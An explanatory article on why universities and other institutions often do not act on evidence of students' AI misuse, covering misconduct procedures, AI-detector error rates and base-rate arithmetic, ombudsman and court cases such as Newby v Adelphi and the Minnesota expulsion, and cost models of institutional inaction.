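# Institutions that receive evidence of AI misuse but decline to act on it

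## How evidence of AI misuse becomes a decision, or does not

Schools, universities, scientific journals, online platforms, employers and AI companies all have rules about how people may use artificial intelligence. A student may not hand in a chatbot's essay as their own work, for example, and a chatbot's user may not ask it to help plan an attack. To enforce such a rule, somebody has to detect the misuse and then somebody has to act on the evidence. Institutions often have evidence of misuse but do nothing with it, or do less than their own rules provide for. People disagree about whether this is a fault. Some defend restraint because the evidence is so often uncertain, while others suspect institutions of sparing themselves the trouble of acting. Some would rather redesign the task so that misuse gains nothing, and some want the law to impose a duty to act.

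In May 2025, the philosophy news site Daily Nous published *The Integrity of Academic Integrity Enforcement*, an anonymous letter from an academic integrity officer at a public liberal arts college in the United States. According to the letter, several lecturers had reported two students for generating papers with AI in courses that expressly forbade it, and every essay contained fabricated references. College policy allowed charges over past semesters when new evidence came up, but the administration refused to let the cases go to a hearing and would not say why. Hearings would probably have kept the students from graduating that month. One student's parents had contacted the state governor's office, which sent the administration at least one email, and the officer suspected that this pressure explained the refusal. A reader of the site guessed instead that someone had threatened to sue.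 Because the letter does not name the college, its administrators have not given their side.

### From flag to sanction

An accusation of AI misuse starts with a flag, a signal from software or a person that someone may have misused AI. A flag becomes a finding only after a human review, a formal report and a hearing. The finding is followed by a sanction, any appeal and, in some institutions, publication of the result. The University of York in England describes most of this process in its *Academic Misconduct Policy and Procedures 2025/26*.

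At York, the examiner who marks the work normally reports suspected misuse to the module coordinator, the academic in charge of the course, who makes the final decision on whether to start a case. If the two agree that the work shows only "poor academic practice", such as careless referencing, the student gets feedback and perhaps a lower mark, and nobody investigates. If they go ahead, the examiner writes up specific evidence, and an administrator passes the file to a colleague in the department who sits on the university's misconduct panels. That colleague alone decides, ideally within two working days, whether there is a case to answer. The test is whether the evidence would justify a finding of misconduct if the student offered no denial or explanation. If it would not, the colleague sends the work back and closes the case.

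The remaining cases go to a panel of three academics, normally with the same chair each time. The student receives all the evidence, has seven working days to respond and can ask for an interview. The panel may not treat a refusal to answer as a sign of guilt. These protections, along with the right to appeal, are the usual elements of due process. York's standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which means the panel must think misconduct more likely than not. This is a good deal lower than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt", so the panel can properly find against a student even if it has some doubt. If it does, it takes the penalty from a fixed table, and the usual penalty for work that another person or an AI produced is a mark of zero.

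Appeals mostly protect the accused. Under Imperial College London's *Academic Misconduct Policy and Procedure* (2023), a student has ten working days to appeal, on grounds such as procedural irregularity or unfair treatment. The appeal panel can quash the finding or reduce the penalty, but cannot increase it. A student still dissatisfied can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales. The lecturer who reported the work has no equivalent right to appeal if the panel dismisses the case, although York allows a representative of its assessment committee to appeal.

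Imperial reports totals to its Senate without naming anyone. A journal names those involved, since its main sanction is a public retraction notice. At AI companies, software flags a conversation, staff review it, and the company may close the account or pass the case to the police.

### Ways of not acting

The simplest way for evidence not to lead to a decision is for no one to open a case. Nowak (2026), in *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct*, interviewed ten members of York's misconduct panels in late 2022 and early 2023, just as ChatGPT was coming into use. One of them said that many cases never reached a panel, which left the students who did face charges wondering why their friends had not. Another said that when a marker suspected a student of buying an essay, colleagues were "very reluctant to rely on a linguistic analysis" without something as plain as a price tag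 from the seller. Bought essays are the closest precedent for chatbot essays, because both are new text with no source to match against.

An institution can also close a case without a hearing. At Imperial College London, when an allegation looks minor or technical, the department's investigator may consult the chair of the examiners and close the case with no further action. This will often be the right decision, since the evidence may be thin or someone may have been flagged wrongly. But outsiders can't tell a sound closure from a convenient one, because both leave the same record, if they leave any.

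An institution may also respond with something milder than a misconduct penalty. A reader of Daily Nous who thought misconduct penalties hopeless suggested failing the essay for its poor quality instead. Another reader, Justin Kalef, objected that a university which treats clear dishonesty as a mere failure to learn gives everyone more reason to cheat. A quiet fail also does not count as a first offence at York, where some second offences carry heavier penalties. But leniency can be within the rules. The OIA's *Casework note* on AI complaints commends procedures that allow teaching rather than punishment for minor or first offences. Outsiders cannot call a mild response inaction without knowing what the rules provided for, and often they have no way to find out. Times Higher Education reported in *University AI policies 'promise support but deliver surveillance'* (2026) that two-fifths of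 British universities have no AI policy that the public can read.

Delay can have the same effect as a refusal to act. Staff at the University of York may not refer an essay to a panel once they have returned it with marks and feedback. A lecturer there who notices in March that a December essay cites invented books is too late, while at Imperial or the American college the same discovery could still lead to a charge. Delay can also weaken evidence. In one of the case summaries in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a university called a student to a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work, after the detection software Turnitin had flagged it. The student did badly and argued on appeal that the long gap since submission had affected their recall. The OIA found the complaint justified.

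The American case belongs to a different category, in which a superior overrules the person who found the evidence. This makes it harder to defend inaction on the usual ground that nobody could be sure, because the official responsible for judging such evidence had already done so. The case also involved delay, with graduation due that month. Cases tend to mix these forms of inaction, and an administrator who wants to avoid dealing with a matter may be able to use more than one.

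### What each kind of evidence can prove

A detector score is a program's estimate of whether an AI wrote some or all of a text. Unlike a plagiarism report, it comes with no original text to compare with the essay. An academic quoted in The Guardian's *Revealed*, a June 2025 investigation into cheating at British universities, called suspected AI use "near impossible to prove" for that reason, whatever percentage the detector gives. York forbids its staff to use online detectors. The OIA is less strict and says decision-makers should understand the software's strengths and limits and weigh its report against the other evidence. A score can justify further investigation, but it is a poor sole basis for a finding.

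Evidence is stronger when it consists of traces in the work itself that anyone can check, such as a stray chatbot phrase or a reference to a book that does not exist. Another reader of Daily Nous pointed out that invented sources are grounds for a charge however the student came by them. York's list of offences supports this, since it lists fabrication separately from false authorship. A fake reference is less secure as evidence that the student used a chatbot. In a second OIA summary, a university found against a postgraduate largely because of hallucinated references. The student said that they had muddled their citations, and produced the correct sources along with earlier versions of the essay. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why this failed to persuade it, and the university agreed to reconsider the case. The case shows that a university with this kind of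 evidence still has to answer the student's defence, though it does not show that the student was innocent. Such evidence may also be getting rarer as students learn to check their references before they submit.

Version histories record how a document was written. Michelle Mason Bizri, a philosopher who commented on the Daily Nous letter, has students write in a shared online document and replays their writing with a browser add-on. The replay makes it easy to see when a student pasted in a finished draft, and the students Bizri confronts typically confess. The method fails if a student retypes a chatbot's essay with convincing pauses and revisions. Bizri thought that faking this would take more time than writing the paper, until another reader replied that software could do it quite easily. Usage logs, which an AI company or an employer may hold, are more direct evidence. They show what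 requests were made from an account and when, but not always who made them or how the answers were used.

Class-wide evidence shows that many members of a group misused AI, but not which ones. Suppose that 200 students average 80 on a take-home paper and 50 on a supervised exam covering the same material. The lecturer has good reason to suspect widespread cheating but no case against any one student. If the lecturer learned that 60 per cent had cheated, that figure alone would meet a "more likely than not" standard against every student, and a panel that relied on it would punish 80 honest students along with the 120 who cheated. A finding against a student needs evidence that ties that student to the act, so class-wide evidence is a better basis for changing the assessment than for punishing individuals.

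A student's testimony can settle a case. In a third OIA summary, a student who had not disclosed AI use on the declaration form told examiners during a viva that AI had helped with their dissertation. The university gave a zero. The student complained that they had received no credit for being honest, but the OIA let the mark stand. Whether a statement counts as an admission, however, depends on how the panel interprets it. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student, not a native speaker of English, who told a panel about searching Google for synonyms. The panel treated this as a confession that the student had paraphrased with AI. The OIA partly upheld that student's complaint.

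Much of what markers notice is weaker evidence than any of this. The signs in York's guidance include an essay far better than the student's earlier work, texts the course never covered, and odd editing times in the file. Under the guidance, a case may start as a gut feeling, provided the examiner can then point to specifics.

### Fourteen cases at Imperial

Some universities publish figures. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* is a small table covering two years. In 2023/24 it has four cases. In 2024/25 it has 14, of which eight were in medicine, five in engineering and one in the business school. Twelve of the 14 were proven and two were not. The twelve penalties were:

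| Penalty | Students |
|---|---|
| Informal reprimand | 1 |
| Zero for the assessment, with a capped resubmission | 2 |
| Zero for the module, with a resubmission for credit only | 5 |
| Zero for the whole year, with capped retakes | 3 |
| Expulsion | 1 |

The university was willing to punish, since 86 per cent of the allegations succeeded and nine of the twelve students lost at least a whole module's mark.

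The table cannot show how many cases were left out of it. It has a column for cases sent back to departments, which suggests that it counts only those that reached the central process. Imperial's 2023 procedure leaves minor offences to departments, which record them separately. The same procedure treats AI-written work as either plagiarism or dishonest practice, and the table has no column for plagiarism, so AI cases charged as plagiarism may be missing too. Most importantly, the table omits any case in which a lecturer spots a chatbot essay and lets it go. It therefore cannot be used to work out the action rate, the share of detected cases in which the institution takes any recorded step. The table would give a rate of 14 out of 14, because a case appears only if a step was recorded. If lecturers had noticed another 86 cases that year and reported none of them, the true rate would be 14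 per cent and the table would be the same.

### Why the records are thin

Many universities cannot say how many cases of AI misuse they have handled. In *FOI_25-138 Artificial Intelligence and academic misconduct* (2025), the University of East Anglia refused a request for its number of AI cases because it did not file them separately. Staff would have had to spend 75.5 hours reading 453 plagiarism and collusion files from a single year, at ten minutes each, and the law lets a university refuse requests that would take more than 18 hours. The refusal was lawful and may well have been sincere. The Guardian got some data from 131 of the 155 universities it asked, and found that more than 27 per cent did not record AI misuse as its own category in 2023/24. According to The Boar (2025), a student newspaper, nine of the 24 research-intensive universities in the Russell Group kept no data on disciplining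 AI use. The others had each investigated an average of 74 students and punished 51, and most of them added that departments might have handled further cases.

Inaction is harder still to count, because it seldom produces a document. The known cases come mostly from insiders, lawsuits, audits and information requests, and each source is skewed. An insider who goes public is usually convinced of the evidence. Information requests return only what somebody chose to file. Complaints and lawsuits come largely from people whom an institution did punish. Almost all the AI complaints that reach the OIA are from students who have been through a misconduct procedure, and the ombudsman notes that it cannot tell from its data how much AI use goes undetected. A student who benefits from a dropped case has no reason to complain about it. A classmate or outsider can report a suspicion to York, normally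 under their own name, but the university will not tell an outsider the details of what it did in response.

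## The case for restraint when the evidence is uncertain

Defenders of restraint argue that a detector's flag is not enough to prove misconduct. The flag means that a text resembles AI writing, but to punish the student, a university has to show that the student broke a particular rule. In England and Wales, the OIA places that burden on the university. If the university cannot meet it, defenders say, it should drop the case, even if the marker is still convinced that the student broke the rule.

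Aformeziem, a doctoral student at the University of Strathclyde, makes this argument for British universities, and wants them to stop using detection software as their main evidence until independent researchers have validated it. Aformeziem also wants the OIA and the Quality Assurance Agency, another national body for higher education, to declare that a detection score alone cannot justify discipline. Aformeziem worries most about international students, who make up 24 per cent of students in British higher education, and says detectors are especially likely to mistake their English for a machine's. Aformeziem does not excuse cheating, and would check authorship in other ways, such as oral examinations.

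A wrongful finding can cost a student a degree, and a foreign student may also lose the right to stay in the country. Even an accusation that is not upheld can do harm. Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, surveyed 22 Australian students whose universities had investigated them for misconduct of any kind. More than half reported extremely severe anxiety during the investigation, and only three had normal scores for depression, anxiety and stress. The sample was tiny, and the students described their feelings from memory.

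How sure a panel should be depends on how the harm of a wrongful finding compares with the harm of letting a cheat go. If the two are equally bad, "more likely than not" is the right standard. If a wrongful finding is nine times as bad, the panel should be 90 per cent sure before it punishes anyone. At that level, one in every ten students it punishes is innocent, and the harm to that student equals the harm of letting the other nine go. Most people who favour restraint seem to have something like the second ratio in mind, so they are asking for more certainty than the written standard at a university like York requires.

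### How often a flag is wrong

A false positive is a flag on someone who did nothing wrong. The share of flags that are false positives depends on the share of AI texts the detector catches, the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and the base rate, which is the share of all essays in which a student misused AI.

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 80 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If AI wrote 1,000 of the essays (10 per cent), the detector flags 800 of them and 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so about 10 per cent of its 890 flags are wrong. If AI wrote only 200 (2 per cent), the same detector flags 160 of them and 98 of the 9,800 human essays, so about 38 per cent of its 258 flags are wrong.

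In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of AI texts that the detector catches and *f* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]. With *d* at 80 per cent, this gives:

| Base rate | Wrong flags if *f* is 1% | Wrong flags if *f* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

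The share of human essays that a detector wrongly flags, *f*, is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. According to the Miami Herald's *Inside college AI cheating wars*, a June 2026 report on American universities, Turnitin puts its error rate at less than 1 per cent. If that figure is *f*, it does not mean that 99 per cent of flagged students cheated.

Nobody knows the true base rate of misuse. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports Turnitin's finding that 53.6 per cent of the Australian submissions it checked between October 2025 and April 2026 contained some AI text, and 10 per cent were more than 80 per cent AI-written. But these figures rely on the software whose accuracy is at issue, and many courses permit some use of AI. Evidence from one American master's programme in public policy comes closer to a rate of misuse, because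 the programme banned AI and made applicants sign a statement that they had not used it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports the results of running the programme's applications through GPTZero, a commercial detector. In the 2025 cycle, 56 per cent of applicants had submitted at least one essay that it classed as AI-written. Where misuse is that common, very few flags are wrong, so the base rate gives little support to restraint.

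Even at a base rate of 2 per cent, a flag from the first detector is more likely right than wrong. Most flags would be mistaken only if the base rate fell below about 1.2 per cent. A panel could therefore convict on a flag alone and still meet the balance of probabilities, but doing so in all 258 cases would punish 98 honest students. Class-wide evidence raises the same problem. The argument for restraint therefore also needs the premise that accused students must be able to examine and answer the evidence against them. A detector score is weak by this standard because it gives the student no source to check.

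The usual remedy is to look for more evidence. In the example, the base rate of 2 per cent gives odds of 1 to 49 that an essay is AI-written. The detector is 80 times as likely to flag an AI essay as a human one, so a flag raises the odds to 80 to 49, or about 62 per cent. If the essay also has a feature that is ten times as common in AI essays as in human ones, the odds rise to 800 to 49, or about 94 per cent. This calculation works only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first, which rules out a second detector that responds to the same features of style.

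Universities differ on how much weight to give an AI detector's score. Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* leaves lecturers to weigh the score with the other evidence and decide whether a violation is more likely than not. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *AI and Academic Integrity* advises against using detectors in misconduct decisions at all. At the other extreme, *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) reports that some universities set a score above which they may take disciplinary action.

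### How accurate detectors are now

Much of the case against detectors goes back to 2023, when researchers at Stanford University tested seven of them. The detectors flagged more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) links the errors to low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the next word. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words, which makes their text more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

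Some universities gave up on the detection software. Aformeziem lists the University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses in 2024, Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia in January 2026. Aformeziem also cites the Stanford result as evidence about current tools, but tests from 2026 suggest that the leading commercial detectors now make far fewer mistakes on human writing.

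In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged almost no application essays from the three years before ChatGPT. They also found no sign that it made more mistakes on international applicants or on people who had taken an English-language test. This is direct evidence against the old bias, at least for this detector and this kind of essay.

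If Pangram's false-positive rate held for student essays, a much smaller share of flags would be wrong. Pangram missed 45.2 per cent of AI-rewritten abstracts in the health sciences, its worst field. Even at that miss rate, if 2 per cent of essays were AI-written, it would flag about 110 AI essays in 10,000 and only two honest ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags would be wrong. At a false-positive rate of 0.11 per cent, the top of the study's confidence interval, the share would be about 9 per cent. Pangram flags few honest writers partly because it lets many AI texts through. Even in its best field, the social sciences, it missed 26.5 per cent.

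Other detectors are much worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available research detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers of English. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the study treated as human writing, false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Professional editing raised one detector's rate from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent and lowered another's from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent. None of the 13 was a commercial product of the kind universities buy, and one of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing firm that supplied the manuscripts. Still, a lecturer who uses the first free detector they find does not know where its false-positive rate falls in that range.

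Whether non-native writers still face a higher risk probably depends on the detector, the language and the length of the text. Turnitin has reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper describes the evidence on autistic writers as anecdotal. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the pattern in English.

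The hardest cases are texts that a person wrote and an AI then edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015. But Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of the polished versions, depending on the period, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 per cent. Those flags are correct if a course forbids all AI help, but they are false positives if it allows students to polish their language.

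Suppose that of 10,000 essays, 1,000 are wholly AI-written, against the rules, and another 2,000 are students' own work, polished with AI as the rules allow. A detector that catches 80 per cent of the first group and flags 38 per cent of the second will flag 800 essays that broke the rules and 760 that followed them. Almost half the flags are then wrong, even if the detector never flags an essay written without AI. The real share might be lower, because the chatbot in the study had instructions to rewrite the prose, which is more than correcting grammar. Still, a detector with a tiny error rate on text from before ChatGPT can be wrong about many of the essays it flags now.

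Pangram flagged 15 per cent of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9 per cent. Pangram's rate was 2.1 per cent in chemistry and 26.6 per cent in theology. Perhaps theologians use chatbots more, or their prose looks more like a chatbot's. Nobody recorded how the abstracts were written, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Karr and colleagues also put the chatbot's versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to get past detectors, and fewer than 4 per cent were still flagged. A student who openly uses AI to tidy up an essay may therefore run a greater risk of being flagged than one who pays to disguise an essay written by a chatbot. Moorhouse and Jia describe students in Hong Kong who buy a detector report online for a few dollars, then edit the essay and check it again until the score looks safe.

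### What happened when universities acted

Staff at Australian Catholic University (ACU) referred nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them involving AI. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports these figures from internal documents seen by the broadcaster ABC. ACU called the figures "substantially overstated". It said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that it immediately threw out any case in which Turnitin's AI score was the only evidence.

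The ABC's documents suggest that ACU regularly relied on Turnitin's AI score alone. One paramedic student, whose essay Turnitin marked as 84 per cent AI, asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. While the detector was in use, ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* told lecturers that a Turnitin result should not be the sole evidence for an allegation. So ACU already had the rule that defenders of restraint ask for, and the dispute is over whether staff followed it.

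Much of the harm at ACU came from how long investigations took. The university investigated a nursing student named Madeleine for six months before clearing her. Meanwhile, her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. ACU admitted that investigations had been too slow and said it regretted the effect on some students. In March 2025, ACU (2025) announced a pilot that would turn the detector off, though lecturers could still refer cases on other evidence. The quarter of cases that were dismissed is not a false-positive rate, since a university may drop a case against a guilty student for lack of proof.

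The outcomes of the six cases that the OIA summarised in July 2025 also depended on procedure. Detection software had flagged the work of four of the students, and each of them at least had their case reconsidered. Of these four complaints, the OIA upheld two in full and one in part, and the fourth was settled. It rejected the other two, one from the student who had admitted using AI and one from an MBA student who thought a marker's feedback was AI-written.

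The student with the strongest claim to innocence was autistic. The software had flagged one of the student's earlier essays, and the university had accepted then that no AI was involved. A detector that misreads someone's style once may well do so again, so false positives may not be random. The OIA accepted that the panel had considered the substance of the essay as well as the software's report. But the panel erred by passing over the student's plans and notes, comparing the essay with other work without showing the student all of that work, and giving too few reasons. When the university reconsidered, it found no misconduct.

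The other two upheld complaints involved similar faults. In one, the university based its decision on a viva held long after submission and had shown the student none of the evidence beforehand. In the case of the student who looked up synonyms, the university never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. A separate finding of collusion against that student stood. The ombudsman did not itself decide who had written the essay in any of these cases.

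A New York court took much the same approach to Adelphi University, a private institution on Long Island. In November 2024 a history professor there gave a zero to an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, after Turnitin scored it as 100 per cent AI. Newby denied using AI to write it and submitted results from two other detectors that had classed the essay as human. The university found against Newby and ordered the student to attend a plagiarism workshop. The penalty was mild, but CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that Newby's parents learned a second offence could mean expulsion.

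*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The main reason was an email the professor sent Newby the day after the university's decision. The professor had expected the integrity office to make up its own mind, and advised Newby to write back that the essay "was not written with Al". In the judge's view, this undermined the charge on which everything else rested. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser and let the officer who issued the finding decide the appeal against it. The ruling does not decide who wrote the essay, although CBS News reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI. Nor does it reject detectors as evidence, and it criticises Adelphi for ignoring two detector results that favoured Newby.

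The University of Minnesota won its case, although it had imposed a much heavier penalty. In August 2024, Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, took an eight-hour exam that prohibited AI. According to *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a summary by the law firm LCW, the graders found examples and phrasing in Yang's answers that were nearly identical to ChatGPT's. Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response. A panel of staff and students held a full hearing, where Yang was represented by an advocate who could question witnesses. A vice provost who had not sat on the panel decided the appeal. The university expelled Yang, who therefore lost the legal right to remain in the United States.

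A federal court dismissed Yang's lawsuit in October 2025, holding that the notice, hearing and appeal satisfied due process. In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) explains that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. The panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and it pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and Yang's inconsistent testimony. It asked only whether substantial evidence supported the university's conclusion, and found that it did.

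Adelphi lost its case over requiring a student to take a three-hour course, while Minnesota won its case over an expulsion, largely because Minnesota had given the student a proper hearing. These rulings are good support for restraint in reaching a finding, but not for declining to open a case, since neither court told universities to ignore suspected cheating.

### Objections and replies

The argument for restraint based on detector errors will weaken if detectors keep improving. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs academic integrity at the University of California, San Diego, doubts that wrongful accusations are common even now. She told the Miami Herald that the hundreds of accused students she has met do not generally act like people shocked by a false charge. That is one official's impression, and an innocent student may look frightened rather than shocked. A stronger reason for restraint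 is that even a perfect test for AI wording would not show whether a student had broken a rule that permits some AI help, or give the student specific evidence to respond to.

A university that switches off its AI detector often relies on markers' instincts instead. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln tells staff that the best evidence often comes from their own intuition. Isley and colleagues tested such intuition on five admissions officers, who each read up to 100 essays, half of them probably AI-written. Shown one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPTZero classed as human about a third of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written. On this evidence, people are much less accurate than the best software. But a marker can give reasons for suspicion,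 such as the essay's use of a theory the course never covered, and the student can respond to them.

Restraint in formal cases may also lead academics to punish students informally. Jiahui Luo and Phillip Dawson interviewed 33 academics in southern China about how they mark work when they suspect AI use or a student has declared it. Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* (2025) reports that some deducted marks even where the assignment allowed AI, but changed their minds when the interviewers pointed out that the guidelines permitted it. Students often did not know what their markers expected. A student who loses marks this way receives no charge, evidence or hearing. Aldan Creo, a master's student at San Diego, told the Miami Herald that an instructor had halved a maths grade because the explanations seemed too detailed to be human. Creo now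 deliberately writes more carelessly.

The master's programme in public policy suggests how large such penalties can be. It never ran applications through a detector and had no procedure for breaches of its ban. Yet Isley and colleagues estimate that applicants who used AI were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in than similar applicants who did not, or 6 points after adjusting for the better quality of their essays. Differences that the researchers could not measure may explain part of this. In the experiment, officers gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and the applicant's background. After the same adjustments, GPTZero's classification of the essay made no detectable difference to the mark. An honest applicant whose style aroused suspicion would presumably have been marked down as much as one who had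 broken the ban. The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

Neither study shows that markers dock grades because they cannot use the formal disciplinary process, though that is a plausible inference. A defender of restraint can answer that informal penalties also break the principle, since they punish students on suspicion. To keep marking separate from discipline, Luo and Dawson propose that a marker may deduct marks for AI use if, and only if, it prevented the student from showing what the assignment was meant to assess. AI-written prose could fairly lose marks in a language course, where writing is the skill being tested, but might not in a course that assesses something else. Markers would have to tell students this in advance, and they would still need some way to know who had used AI.

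The argument is weakest when the work itself contains traces anyone can check. A year before the exam, Yang had handed in homework that included an instruction to rewrite the text in a casual style, "like a foreign student write but no ai", according to the technology site TechSpot. Yang said AI had only checked the English, and the university gave a warning but no punishment. Base rates matter little here, because hardly any honest essay contains such a line. Invented references are misconduct in themselves, so a panel can act on them without deciding whether AI was involved.

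The student may still have an explanation, as the OIA settlement over muddled citations showed, and a fair process has to hear it. But that is a reason to hold a hearing, which the administration in the Daily Nous letter refused to allow.

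## The case that institutions avoid acting because acting costs them

Critics argue that institutions ignore cases because acting is more trouble for them. Uncertain evidence cannot explain why a college would refuse to hold a hearing, since a hearing is how it would settle the doubt. A lecturer with 90 essays to mark or an administrator who dreads a lawsuit can let a case go for understandable reasons, without being corrupt.

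### The cost threshold

Suppose an official must decide whether to punish a student, and the probability that the student misused AI is *p*. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful finding and *M* the cost of a missed offence. Punishing the student is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. Punishing is the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to

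*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If *W* is 9 and *M* is 1, the threshold is 90 per cent, which a defender of restraint might choose purely out of fairness. But most of the harm from a missed offence falls on people outside the institution, such as honest graduates whose degrees lose value and employers who hire someone unqualified. If the institution bears only a tenth of *M*, and the official counts only what the institution bears, the threshold rises to 9/9.1, or about 99 per cent. The official will then act only if the chance of being wrong is no more than about one in 91, instead of one in ten.

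The institution does not bear all of *W* either. A wrongly expelled student loses a degree, while the university may lose only some legal fees. If the institution bore a tenth of both *M* and *W*, the threshold would return to 90 per cent. The argument therefore works only if the institution bears a larger share of *W* than of *M*. If it bore all of *M* and a tenth of *W*, the threshold would fall to 47 per cent and the institution would punish too readily. Something like this may have happened at Australian Catholic University, where students bore most of the harm from slow investigations.

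Investigating also costs something, whether or not the student is guilty. If that cost is *C*, the official should act only when *p* exceeds (*W* + *C*) / (*W* + *M*). With *W* still at 9, the thresholds are:

| Share of *M* the institution bears | *C* = 0 | *C* = 0.05 | *C* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (*M* = 1) | 90% | 90.5% | 95% |
| A tenth (*M* = 0.1) | 98.9% | 99.5% | Never act |

If *C* is larger than the institution's share of *M*, no evidence, not even a signed confession, would make the case worth pursuing. Fear of a wrongful finding alone cannot have this effect, because the certainty required, *W* / (*W* + *M*), is always below 100 per cent.

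Suppose that an investigation always reveals the truth, so there is no risk of a wrongful finding. It is then worth opening whenever *pM* is greater than *C*. With *C* at 0.05, an official who counts the whole of *M* should investigate any suspicion above 5 per cent, but one who counts only a tenth of it should wait until the suspicion passes 50 per cent. Ignoring other people's losses therefore affects whether anyone investigates a case much more than it affects how sure a panel must be at the end.

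### Who pays for each mistake

A student wrongly found to have cheated can complain, with documents and usually a right of appeal, but the honest classmates harmed by a missed offence seldom complain because they do not know it happened. Sever (2026), in *When the Algorithm Is Wrong*, warns colleges that they risk significant legal liability if they treat a detector's result as conclusive. The main example is a lawsuit against Yale by a French-born student on its executive MBA programme, who alleges that the university pushed for a false confession and discriminated against a non-native speaker of English. A college could respond to that warning by running better hearings or, more cheaply, by holding fewer of them.

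Staff time is a more ordinary cost. The Parliament of Australia's *Education quality and the student experience*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry into university governance, includes evidence from two researchers that universities pay some casual staff for only ten minutes to mark a piece of work and comment on it. A marker on those terms who spends two hours comparing an essay with its sources does that work unpaid. The decision rule also applies to individuals, and for this marker *C* is large and *M* is close to zero.

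A university that expels a fee-paying student loses the income whether or not the student is guilty, so lost fees add to *C*. Wonkhe's *What happens when universities stop asking questions* describes this conflict of interest in England, where 40 per cent of universities are in deficit and many depend on international students. Its examples are falsified documents and cheating in language tests rather than AI. Another article, on the website of HEPI, a British higher education think tank, argues that academics keep quiet about problems with international recruitment because they worry about their jobs and know that the fees cover much of their wages. But a university loses no fees by giving a zero for one essay, so fee income better explains a reluctance to expel students than a reluctance to open cases at all.

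Concern for reputation can discourage a university from acting or push it to act. A university that catches and counts its cheats may look worse than one that does not. But employers and applicants ought to notice eventually if degrees stop meaning much, as several people warned the Australian inquiry. The economist John Quiggin told the inquiry, however, that the feared fall in demand from international students had not yet appeared. A loss that is years away, and that all the country's universities would share, is a weak reason for any one of them to act now. Pressure from parents or politicians is much more immediate, as the officer in the Daily Nous letter suspected.

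An institution can also benefit from not finding out about misuse. The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term "strategic ignorance" for creating or exploiting unknowns to avoid liability. An administrator who never looks for evidence doesn't have to justify ignoring it. In a 2025 letter to The Guardian, an academic offered this as a possible reason why many British universities had opted out of Turnitin's AI indicator without testing it, suggesting that universities that rely on international fees "would rather not know". A university worried about false positives could have made the same choice.

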